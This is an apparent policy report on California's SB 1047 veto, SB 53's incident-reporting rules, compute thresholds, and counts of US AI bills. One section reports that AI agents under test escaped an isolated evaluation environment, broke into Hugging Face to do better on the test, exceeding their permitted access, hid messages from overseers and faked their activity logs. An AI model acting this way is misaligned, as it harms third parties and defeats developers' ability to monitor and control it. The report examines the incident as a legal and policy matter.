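Wiener replied the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that the veto message faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and said he would have welcomed such comments while there was still time to change the text. He also pointed out that the veto left in place voluntary, unenforceable promises by AI companies.

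Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, responded to Newsom's veto message line by line. He did not believe that Newsom had rejected the bill for covering too little, because a bill that also covered small models would have met more opposition and been more likely to be vetoed. A few weeks before the veto, Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect". After the veto, Nancy Pelosi thanked him for protecting small entrepreneurs and academics, although he had complained in his message that the bill did not cover smaller models.

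This is good evidence about Newsom's motives, but his argument could be correct even if it was insincere. Mowshowitz has a better reply to the proposal to regulate uses, which is that a general model can do whatever its users ask, and the developer has little control over them after release. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it has no control at all. A rule against using AI to build a weapon would not stop anyone who already intended to build one, so the protection has to come earlier, from the company that trains the model.

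Mowshowitz also quotes Michael Cohen, who thought that California could have started with rules for the largest models and extended them later. This applies the stepping-stone claim to a law on future risks. Cohen expected a partial law to be extended, but Newsom feared that it would end the discussion. Neither cited evidence about which usually happens.

### How easily would the public have been reassured?

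The climate experiments, in which the option of a nudge lowered support for a carbon tax, provide some indirect evidence for the third step in Newsom's argument. The nudge and the tax addressed the same problem, as SB 1047 and a stricter law covering small models would have, so the comparison is closer here than for a law on hiring software.

But the experiments also suggest a less drastic remedy than a veto, because the effect disappeared when participants read that the nudge would achieve little. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and used his signing message to explain that it left smaller models unregulated and that he wanted a further bill. He would have had a large audience, since he said the bill had "created its own weather system" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*).

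Ordinary voters may have paid less attention than politicians and celebrities did. In a poll that Ball helped to word neutrally, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Mowshowitz, who reports the result, accepts that most voters had not thought much about the subject. People who had barely heard of SB 1047 are unlikely to have felt much safer because of it. The poll also didn't measure whether respondents would want less regulation afterwards.

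Newsom did not apply his argument consistently either. He signed other AI bills that month, including AB 2655, which required online platforms with at least a million users in California to remove or label deceptive election content. His objection that a size threshold creates false security would apply to this law too, because a smaller platform could also spread a damaging fake, and voters might wrongly assume that the state had dealt with election deepfakes.

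Newsom signed 17 bills on specific AI problems that year, by KQED's count, and he mentions this record twice in his veto message. These laws on present harms helped him justify vetoing the main bill on future risks without seeming to neglect AI. This is the best evidence from the SB 1047 case for the claim that regulating today's AI diverts attention from future risks.

The veto is weak evidence that regulating today's AI diverts attention from future risks. Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if he had signed no other AI bills. The legislature also passed SB 1047 in the same session as the 17 other AI bills, so work on present harms had not taken the time or votes it needed to pass.

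### A model on each side of the line

Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, has published figures that help check Newsom's claim about smaller models. The table applies the bill's two tests to xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025.

| | Grok 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | About 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
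| More than 10^26 FLOP? | Yes, about five times as much | No, about a third as much |
| Cost of training | About $490 million | A few tens of millions of dollars |
| More than $100 million? | Yes | No |
| Covered by SB 1047? | Yes | No |

SB 1047 would have required xAI to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor and report incidents for Grok 4. A first violation that caused harm could have cost xAI up to $49 million, and a later one up to $147 million. Anthropic would have had none of these safety duties for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

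Both sets of figures are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 estimate relies largely on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on Anthropic's comments about cost, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range would only equal the threshold.

Outsiders can't tell whether some models fall above or below the bill's compute threshold. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but it labels this speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Under SB 1047, the developer would have assessed the training cost itself. New York employers similarly decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law applies to them, though the cost of computing is less open to interpretation than how much weight a score carries in a hiring decision.

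Ball's remark that the bill covered no public model has been out of date since February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released that month, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its figure for Grok 4 would have to be at least five times too high for no model to have passed the threshold.

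### Why smaller models caught up

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the best models of its time, although it was well below the bill's compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and three times that is 6.3 × 10^25, still below the threshold. If these estimates are right, SB 1047 would have missed most of the leading models released between early 2023 and autumn 2025, not just the small, specialised models Newsom worried about.

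The main reason is a change in how companies train models. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of data, then post-train it to make it more useful. Until recently, most used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, the month of the veto, new post-training techniques produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer use about a tenth as much computing for pre-training without losing performance.

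Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with the same performance would cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. SB 1047's cost test would have covered the first version, at $202 million, but not the second, at $22 million, though the two are equally capable.

GPT-5 shows the same change in a real product. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone if OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern.

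Reasoning models also do more of their computing after training, when someone asks them a question, and they often give better answers when they work for longer. SB 1047 counted only the calculations used in training, so it would have treated a model that answers instantly the same as one that works on a problem for an hour if training each had taken the same number of calculations.

A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. SB 1047 left this unclear, which a company could have exploited to stay below the threshold.

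Smaller models eventually can do much of what only the largest models could do at first. Epoch AI concluded in a review of its 2025 findings that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer are not far behind. Such a model could be below the bill's threshold and still match the model that had worried regulators a year earlier.

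There is less evidence about the specialised models that Newsom mentioned. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had disclosed, so every known biology model used at most a tenth of the training compute needed to fall under SB 1047. But a model that the bill would not have covered is not necessarily dangerous, and Newsom named no small model that could cause mass casualties.

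### What the threshold still gets right

Training compute is a rough indicator of capability, at least among general models of the same period. Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because the extra computing they do while answering may raise their scores.

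The most serious known cyber capabilities have also appeared first in the strongest models of leading laboratories. Claude Mythos Preview, which found flaws in every major operating system, came from Anthropic rather than from a small company with a specialised tool. If open models need most of a year to catch up, a law that covers the first model with a dangerous capability gives everyone else time to prepare. For example, software makers can repair the flaws before an open model can find them.

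This is a better argument for regulating leading developers than for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A laboratory's strongest model is not always the one that took the most compute to train. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, although Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. A threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research would have covered OpenAI regardless of how it divided its compute between experiments and the final training run.

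Under SB 1047, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. In his veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical" but did not mention this provision.

However, the provision would not have fixed the problem he described. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could not change the cost thresholds, which would rise only with inflation. A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so lowering the compute threshold would not have covered a capable model that cost $22 million. Only the legislature could have extended the law to such a model.

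The cost test would also have become more lenient as computing got cheaper. At Grok 4's computing prices, 10^26 FLOP cost about $98 million, so in 2025 the two tests excluded almost the same models. If the price of computing halved, a developer could use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP before spending $100 million, so models just above the compute threshold would be exempt.

A compute threshold without a cost test would come to cover too many models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and that more than 200 would have done so by 2030. A regulator would then have to examine many ordinary models or keep raising the threshold.

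Epoch AI expected the smaller training runs of 2025 to be temporary, because companies would soon run out of easy gains from post-training and return to larger runs. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold per year since 2020. If the next leading models are much larger, SB 1047's threshold would look better than it did in 2025.

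Newsom was therefore largely right that models below the threshold could match those above it. That is a reason to choose a better threshold, and he could have asked for one before the bill reached his desk. Wiener said the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was in the legislature, according to KQED.

### Ball's case for waiting

Ball opposed the bill for a different reason. He argued in Hyperdimensional that it was premature and that it would be better to wait until models had more clearly shown that they could cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers could then write rules for the dangers that seemed most likely. He considered the federal government better suited to the task, and thought the evidence would probably push it to act. He also did not want to set a precedent for regulating new technologies based on almost entirely speculative risks.

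Supporters of SB 1047 replied that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. Ball thought this could be true only if three things happened together. Models would have to go quickly from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe. Someone would have to lose control of them, release them openly or build them with bad intentions. And governments would have to remain indifferent for the 6 to 18 months this took. He found the first fairly believable and the other two unlikely, citing how fast the federal government had acted in the pandemic.

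The history of SB 1047's threshold supports the case for waiting. The drafters used training compute to measure capability, but it became a less reliable guide starting the month of the veto, as reasoning models arrived. A bill written a year later could have taken those models into account. Waiting can keep a law from adopting categories that are outdated before anyone enforces them.

Ball's argument about control looks weaker now that agents have escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests and attacked Hugging Face. He expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to notice and stop malicious customers, since they can monitor how people use their models. But monitoring customers doesn't prevent agents from escaping a company's own tests.

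Even an interested legislature can also act too late, because putting a law into practice can take years. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its first audits would have begun in January 2026, 23 months later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, which is the sort of evidence Ball wanted to wait for. On the same timetable, a bill introduced that month would produce its first audits in March 2028. An emergency law could be faster, but legislators would have to write it in a hurry and would lose some of the careful tailoring Ball hoped to gain by waiting.

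## California's SB 53 and the AI agent attack of July 2026

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to the state. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. The state office that receives these reports concluded that OpenAI did not have to file one.

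SB 53 deals with future risks, so this case can help show whether a weak law on those risks makes people feel safe or delays a stronger one, which is the danger the climate experiments suggest. We can't learn from it whether a law on hiring software distracts anyone from catastrophes.

### A law meant to produce evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which based its advice on the principle of "trust but verify".

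The principle addresses the choice between regulating too early and too late, which had divided Ball and the supporters of SB 1047. Developers know much more about their models than any government does. The group wanted a law that would let developers design their own safety practices but require them to disclose those practices and what they find. Outsiders would check the claims, and lawmakers could then use the evidence to write better rules.

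The report cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as an example of what happens when companies keep their research on risks to themselves. It also cited other fields where governments collect reports of malfunctions and near misses, and so can learn from events that hurt nobody.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turned this advice into four main duties for developers:

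- publish a safety framework explaining how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and secures its models, and then follow it
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of the tests for catastrophic risk and of the part outside evaluators played
- report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
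- send the same office regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is SB 1047's compute threshold without its cost test. All must report incidents and publish at least a basic transparency report. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, summarise their risk tests and send summaries about internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from these larger developers.

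The law provides less verification than the group's slogan suggests. ARI, an advocacy organization that wants stronger rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are also exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

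### Which incidents developers must report

The legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four things. The short names in the table are not in the statute.

| Category | What must happen | Must it cause harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury" | Yes, death or injury |
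| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, on a huge scale |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, death or injury |
| Deception | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, and this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

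Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

If a spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the weights category, even though the spy could then run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The theft would become reportable under that category only once someone was injured because of it, and by then the state would probably know about it from the injuries.

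Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. But it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the developer must decide whether the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### What legislators removed in 2025

These definitions were much broader two months before the bill passed. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote two analyses titled *SB 53* (2025), one for a hearing on 16 July and the other for a hearing on 11 September, six days after a major rewrite of the bill. The table compares the July bill, including changes Wiener had agreed to make, with the law Newsom signed.

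| | July 2025 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights or tampering with them | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
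| A model first reaches a danger level the developer has defined | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries |

According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025) likewise reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill without further amendments. They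 complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

Both analyses say that incident reports should help people deal with potential harms before they become catastrophes. That was a fair description of the July bill. By September, however, the definitions had changed, and three of the four remaining categories applied only after somebody had died or been injured, or after a catastrophe had occurred.

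The legislature left a slightly wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where interference with weights also counts if it damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it creates no duty to report.

The new definition of an incident was the change that mattered in July 2026. Two of the other changes made no difference then, because audits would not have begun until 2030 and the Attorney General's power concerned which companies the law covered, not which incidents they had to report.

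### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

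The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. The news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial damage seems to have been limited. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the attack the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public.

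In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophe, and said that timely reports help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge. The July 2026 attack combined the two dangers, so it was the kind of event the reporting rule was meant to reveal.

### Applying the definition to the attack

SB 53 applies only if at least one of the models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including fine-tuning and other later training. Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law and AI, describe both as frontier models but do not discuss the threshold. Estimates of training compute for earlier OpenAI models are uncertain, so we can't assume that either model exceeded it. If neither did, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the attack, however serious it was.

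If the law does apply, three of the categories are easy to rule out:

- The weights category fails because it requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt.
- The catastrophe category fails because the damage came nowhere near $1 billion.
- The loss-of-control category describes the escape well, but it also requires death or injury.

It is harder to judge whether the attack fits the deception category. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to conceal what they were doing or had simply used every available means of completing the task. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring looks much more like deceiving the developer.

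The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of this kind, and OpenAI was testing skill at cyberattacks. SB 53 is broader than Mission Local's description of it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. The statute applies to unreleased models, and an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. On this point SB 53 fits the attack better than the EU AI Act, which exempts research and testing.

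Most of the uncertainty comes from the remaining condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If this means that the incident itself must have made a catastrophe more likely, the attack may not qualify. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited financial damage to be far from an event that kills more than 50 people, and they note that most improvements in AI also mean more could go wrong.

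But "demonstrates" can also mean that the incident reveals a greater risk than people had recognised. The case for reporting is strong on that reading. Hundreds of agents had evaded their developer's control and then carried out a cyberattack without human direction, and SB 53 lists both among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, was more definite. He told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office's view matters in practice because it receives the reports. But only the attorney general can sue a company for failing to file one, and a court could read the law differently. Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its findings on the logs. Arnold and Llerena's conclusion that the answer is "far from clear" fits the law's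 text better than his.

The July 2025 wording would probably have removed most of this doubt. It required no proof of increased catastrophic risk, so METR's evidence of deception might have been enough. It also made loss of control reportable if it caused any property damage, although lawyers could have argued about whether breaking into a computer system counts.

Uncertainty about whether an incident must be reported is a defect in a reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater risk until they have the details a report is supposed to provide. Under SB 53, the company that has those details decides whether the incident is serious enough to report.

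### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress partly on his record on AI, so he had an interest in saying so. The text of the vetoed bill mostly supports his claim.

The attack closely matches two kinds of safety incident in SB 1047, neither of which requires deception. One is a model behaving autonomously in a way that no user requested, and the other is a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

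However, SB 1047 also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, a requirement much like the one that causes trouble under SB 53. OpenAI could have argued that the attack revealed a risk without demonstrably increasing it, and that breaking into Hugging Face was very different from attacking a power grid. SB 1047 also had a cost test, so an inexpensive model above the compute threshold would fall under SB 53 but not SB 1047. Wiener's claim is probably right if the models were large and expensive enough, but the bill's text doesn't make it certain.

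It is also unclear how much a mandatory report would have added. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to give the date, the reasons the incident qualified, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to say whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily told the public at least that much on 21 July. If its 15 days to report had started then, the report would not have been due until 5 August.

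A broader rule might have helped more with earlier, less visible events. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, according to Mission Local. A duty to report near misses could have given the state about two months' warning. Nobody knows whether officials would have recognised the danger or persuaded OpenAI to stop its tests.

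The outside investigation also had limits that a legal inquiry might not have accepted. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Much of what the public knows about the attack therefore depends on what OpenAI chose to show.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thinks that SB 1047's audits and other safety duties would have helped prevent such incidents. His view is plausible because the bill's first audits would have begun in January 2026, early enough to examine OpenAI's controls before the attack. But the attack alone can't confirm it, since an auditor could have approved the test environment, which OpenAI evidently believed was secure.

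### Did SB 53 reassure people?

Newsom had warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. He acknowledged that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to ARI. The legislature also wrote into the statute that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be needed. The climate experiments suggest that such warnings can prevent false assurance, at least among people who read them.

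Newsom's office gave the clearest sign of false assurance after the attack. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson Tara Gallegos said the outlet was ignoring SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is misleading as a reply to concerns about the reporting rule, because the yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". Even for those three, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

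There is little sign that people who follow AI policy accepted such assurances. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for slower development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois called the attack a "warning shot". They are all unusually well informed, so their alarm is weak evidence about ordinary voters, many of whom may never have heard of SB 53.

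Attorney General Rob Bonta also announced an investigation. Mission Local mentions it in a single sentence that gives no legal basis or outcome, so it is too early to call the investigation a success. But it shows that officials did not consider the matter closed, even though the attack had not triggered a report.

Bonta might be able to enforce SB 53 against OpenAI even if the company had no duty to report the attack. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, which must address the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. But companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can make vague commitments that are hard to violate. Even the maximum penalty for one violation is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

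The yearly incident report, first due from January 2027, could create more false assurance than any politician's statement. If the Office of Emergency Services keeps to its view and developers have reported nothing else, the report could list no critical safety incidents for a year in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all entered outside organisations' systems without permission. Readers who don't know the definition might conclude that nothing serious happened. The office could prevent this by listing the major events that fell outside the definition and explaining why they did.

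### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

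News reports disagree about how large a reversal this was. Constantin writes that OpenAI had once opposed SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", but the 2024 bill was SB 1047, which OpenAI did oppose. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the costs of fragmented regulation without mentioning SB 53, and concludes that the company changed its emphasis.

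The committee's September 2025 list of supporters and opponents backs up Diario TI's account. It names Anthropic as a supporter and several trade groups as opponents, but doesn't include OpenAI. OpenAI could still have lobbied in private or through a trade group. It opposed SB 1047 and had concerns about state laws like SB 53, but there is no known record of it formally opposing SB 53 under its own name.

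The proposal closely fits the Hugging Face attack and may be too narrow as a result. It would cover an agent that could break into another company, even if it did no damage. As publicly described, the proposal would not clearly cover stolen weights or a model that deceived its developer without threatening an outsider. It would also mainly require companies to monitor for incidents, not necessarily to report them to the state.

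Arnold and Llerena would go further by having companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as events that reveal unexpected capabilities or failed safeguards. Under their proposal, an agency could adjust the list as AI changes and demand details after a serious incident. They also warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum standards, a company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

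Under a broader rule, a small team could easily lose the important reports among hundreds of trivial ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports short, allowing more time for incidents that pose no immediate danger, and saving the demanding requirements for the most serious events. This seems reasonable, because a large developer needs very little effort to write a paragraph about an escaped agent.

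*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, defends SB 53's restraint, arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. This is a good argument against telling companies exactly how to build their models, but it also supports a broad reporting rule, because a legislature that waits for demonstrated risks has to find out about them.

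### Has the law delayed its own repair?

If SB 53 had made legislators complacent, we would expect them to lose interest in amending it. The evidence so far is mixed and covers only a few months. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, three weeks after the hearing. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy that day. Newsom later signed limits on firing workers by algorithm and new protections for children who use chatbots, including independent safety audits.

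SB 53's reporting rule apparently didn't change, since experts were still calling for fuller incident reporting in November. A supporter of the diversion claim could point out that California will now have audits for children's chatbots but still has none for frontier models, though lack of time is a simpler explanation. The other bills had been moving through the legislature for months, while an amendment written after the hearing would have had three weeks. Legislators did rewrite SB 53 that quickly in September 2025, but they had already spent months on the bill.

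Lawmakers also kept working on the subject after the session. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that they questioned AI executives and experts at another hearing in October. In September, Wiener and his colleagues from New York and Illinois had asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the pact should not replace legislation.

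The veto of SB 1047 delayed regulation more clearly than SB 53 has. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. That is a guess, but California went another year without any frontier AI law, and the one it then passed did not require audits. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By his account, the governor was the obstacle, not a belief that SB 53 had solved the problem.

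In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to get enough information about serious incidents, build up independent evaluation, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. But some contributors were assessing an approach they had helped design. Singer and Cuéllar had worked on the California report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

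SB 53 is meant to inform later laws, and the attack was an early test of whether it could, but the evidence reached the public by other routes. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, OpenAI chose to explain it, and METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's permission. The state may also have learned something from the confidential summaries about internal use, although outsiders can't check. SB 53's clearest contribution was to give legislators an official to question and a text that OpenAI and others could propose to amend.

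Other states have also used SB 53 as a model, so closing the gap in its definition of a critical safety incident would now take separate amendments in California, New York and Illinois. Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term in the same way. Illinois improved on California's law by requiring independent safety auditors, as one would expect if early laws make later ones easier to pass. But it also copied the definition, which California had narrowed to satisfy opponents.

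## What American lawmakers took up from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, Congress and the fifty state legislatures considered a wide range of AI bills. If laws on present harms crowd out work on future risks, bills on frontier models should stall or disappear as laws on deepfakes, chatbots and hiring accumulate. Bill counts allow a rough test of this, although those who compile them disagree about what qualifies as an AI bill.

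### What counts as an AI bill

State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The bills dealt with subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, but the media call them all "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein object that this label makes the issues hard to understand. It could also contribute to false assurance by making several problems look like one.

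Other counts for 2025 are much lower. The Transparency Coalition (2025) tracked nearly 600 bills. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data privacy, counted 210 in *The State of State AI*. They wanted the bills most likely to affect companies that develop or use AI, so they left out bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and housing.

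Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counts laws in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) and puts those on data centres in a separate group.

| Tally for 2025 | What it covers | Introduced | Enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curl and Rozenshtein | State AI bills of all kinds | Over 1,200 | Almost 150 |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related state bills, to late October | Nearly 600 | 73 |
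| Gluck and colleagues | State bills likely to affect companies, to October | 210 | About 9% |
| Brennen | State AI laws, without data centre laws | – | 159 |

Figures for earlier years are harder to compare. Built In cites an industry association's count of 113 state AI laws in 2024, but the count for 2023 covers technology laws of all kinds. *State lawmakers pass more than 200 tech policy laws in 2024* (NYU Center on Technology Policy, 2024) lists 65 such laws for 2023, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) lists 345 for 2025. The center expanded its count from six policy areas to eight in 2024, which accounts for part of the increase from 2023 to 2024.

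### Many deepfake bills and few on frontier models

Lawmakers have been most active on deepfakes. DU-CAID, which analysed deepfake bills in all fifty states, found one in 2022 and 125 in 2025. By March 2026 the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, had counted 188 in 38 states for that year's sessions alone. Deepfake bills also dominated the AI legislation that governors signed in 2025, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025).

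Gluck and colleagues sort bills by their main subject, but they exclude many deepfake bills because those often create criminal offenses or election rules. Of the 2025 bills they kept, 9.6% concerned employment. The table combines their shares with other counts, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Subject | Introduced | Enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfakes | 125 in 2025, 188 by March 2026 | The largest group of AI laws in 2025 |
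| Chatbots | 3.8% of the 2025 sample, over 100 bills by July 2026 | 5 in 2025, 14 by July 2026 |
| High-risk automated decisions | 11.7% of the 2025 sample | No new stand-alone law in 2025 |
| Frontier models | 2.9% of the 2025 sample, a handful of bills in 2026 | 2 in 2025, 1 in 2026 |

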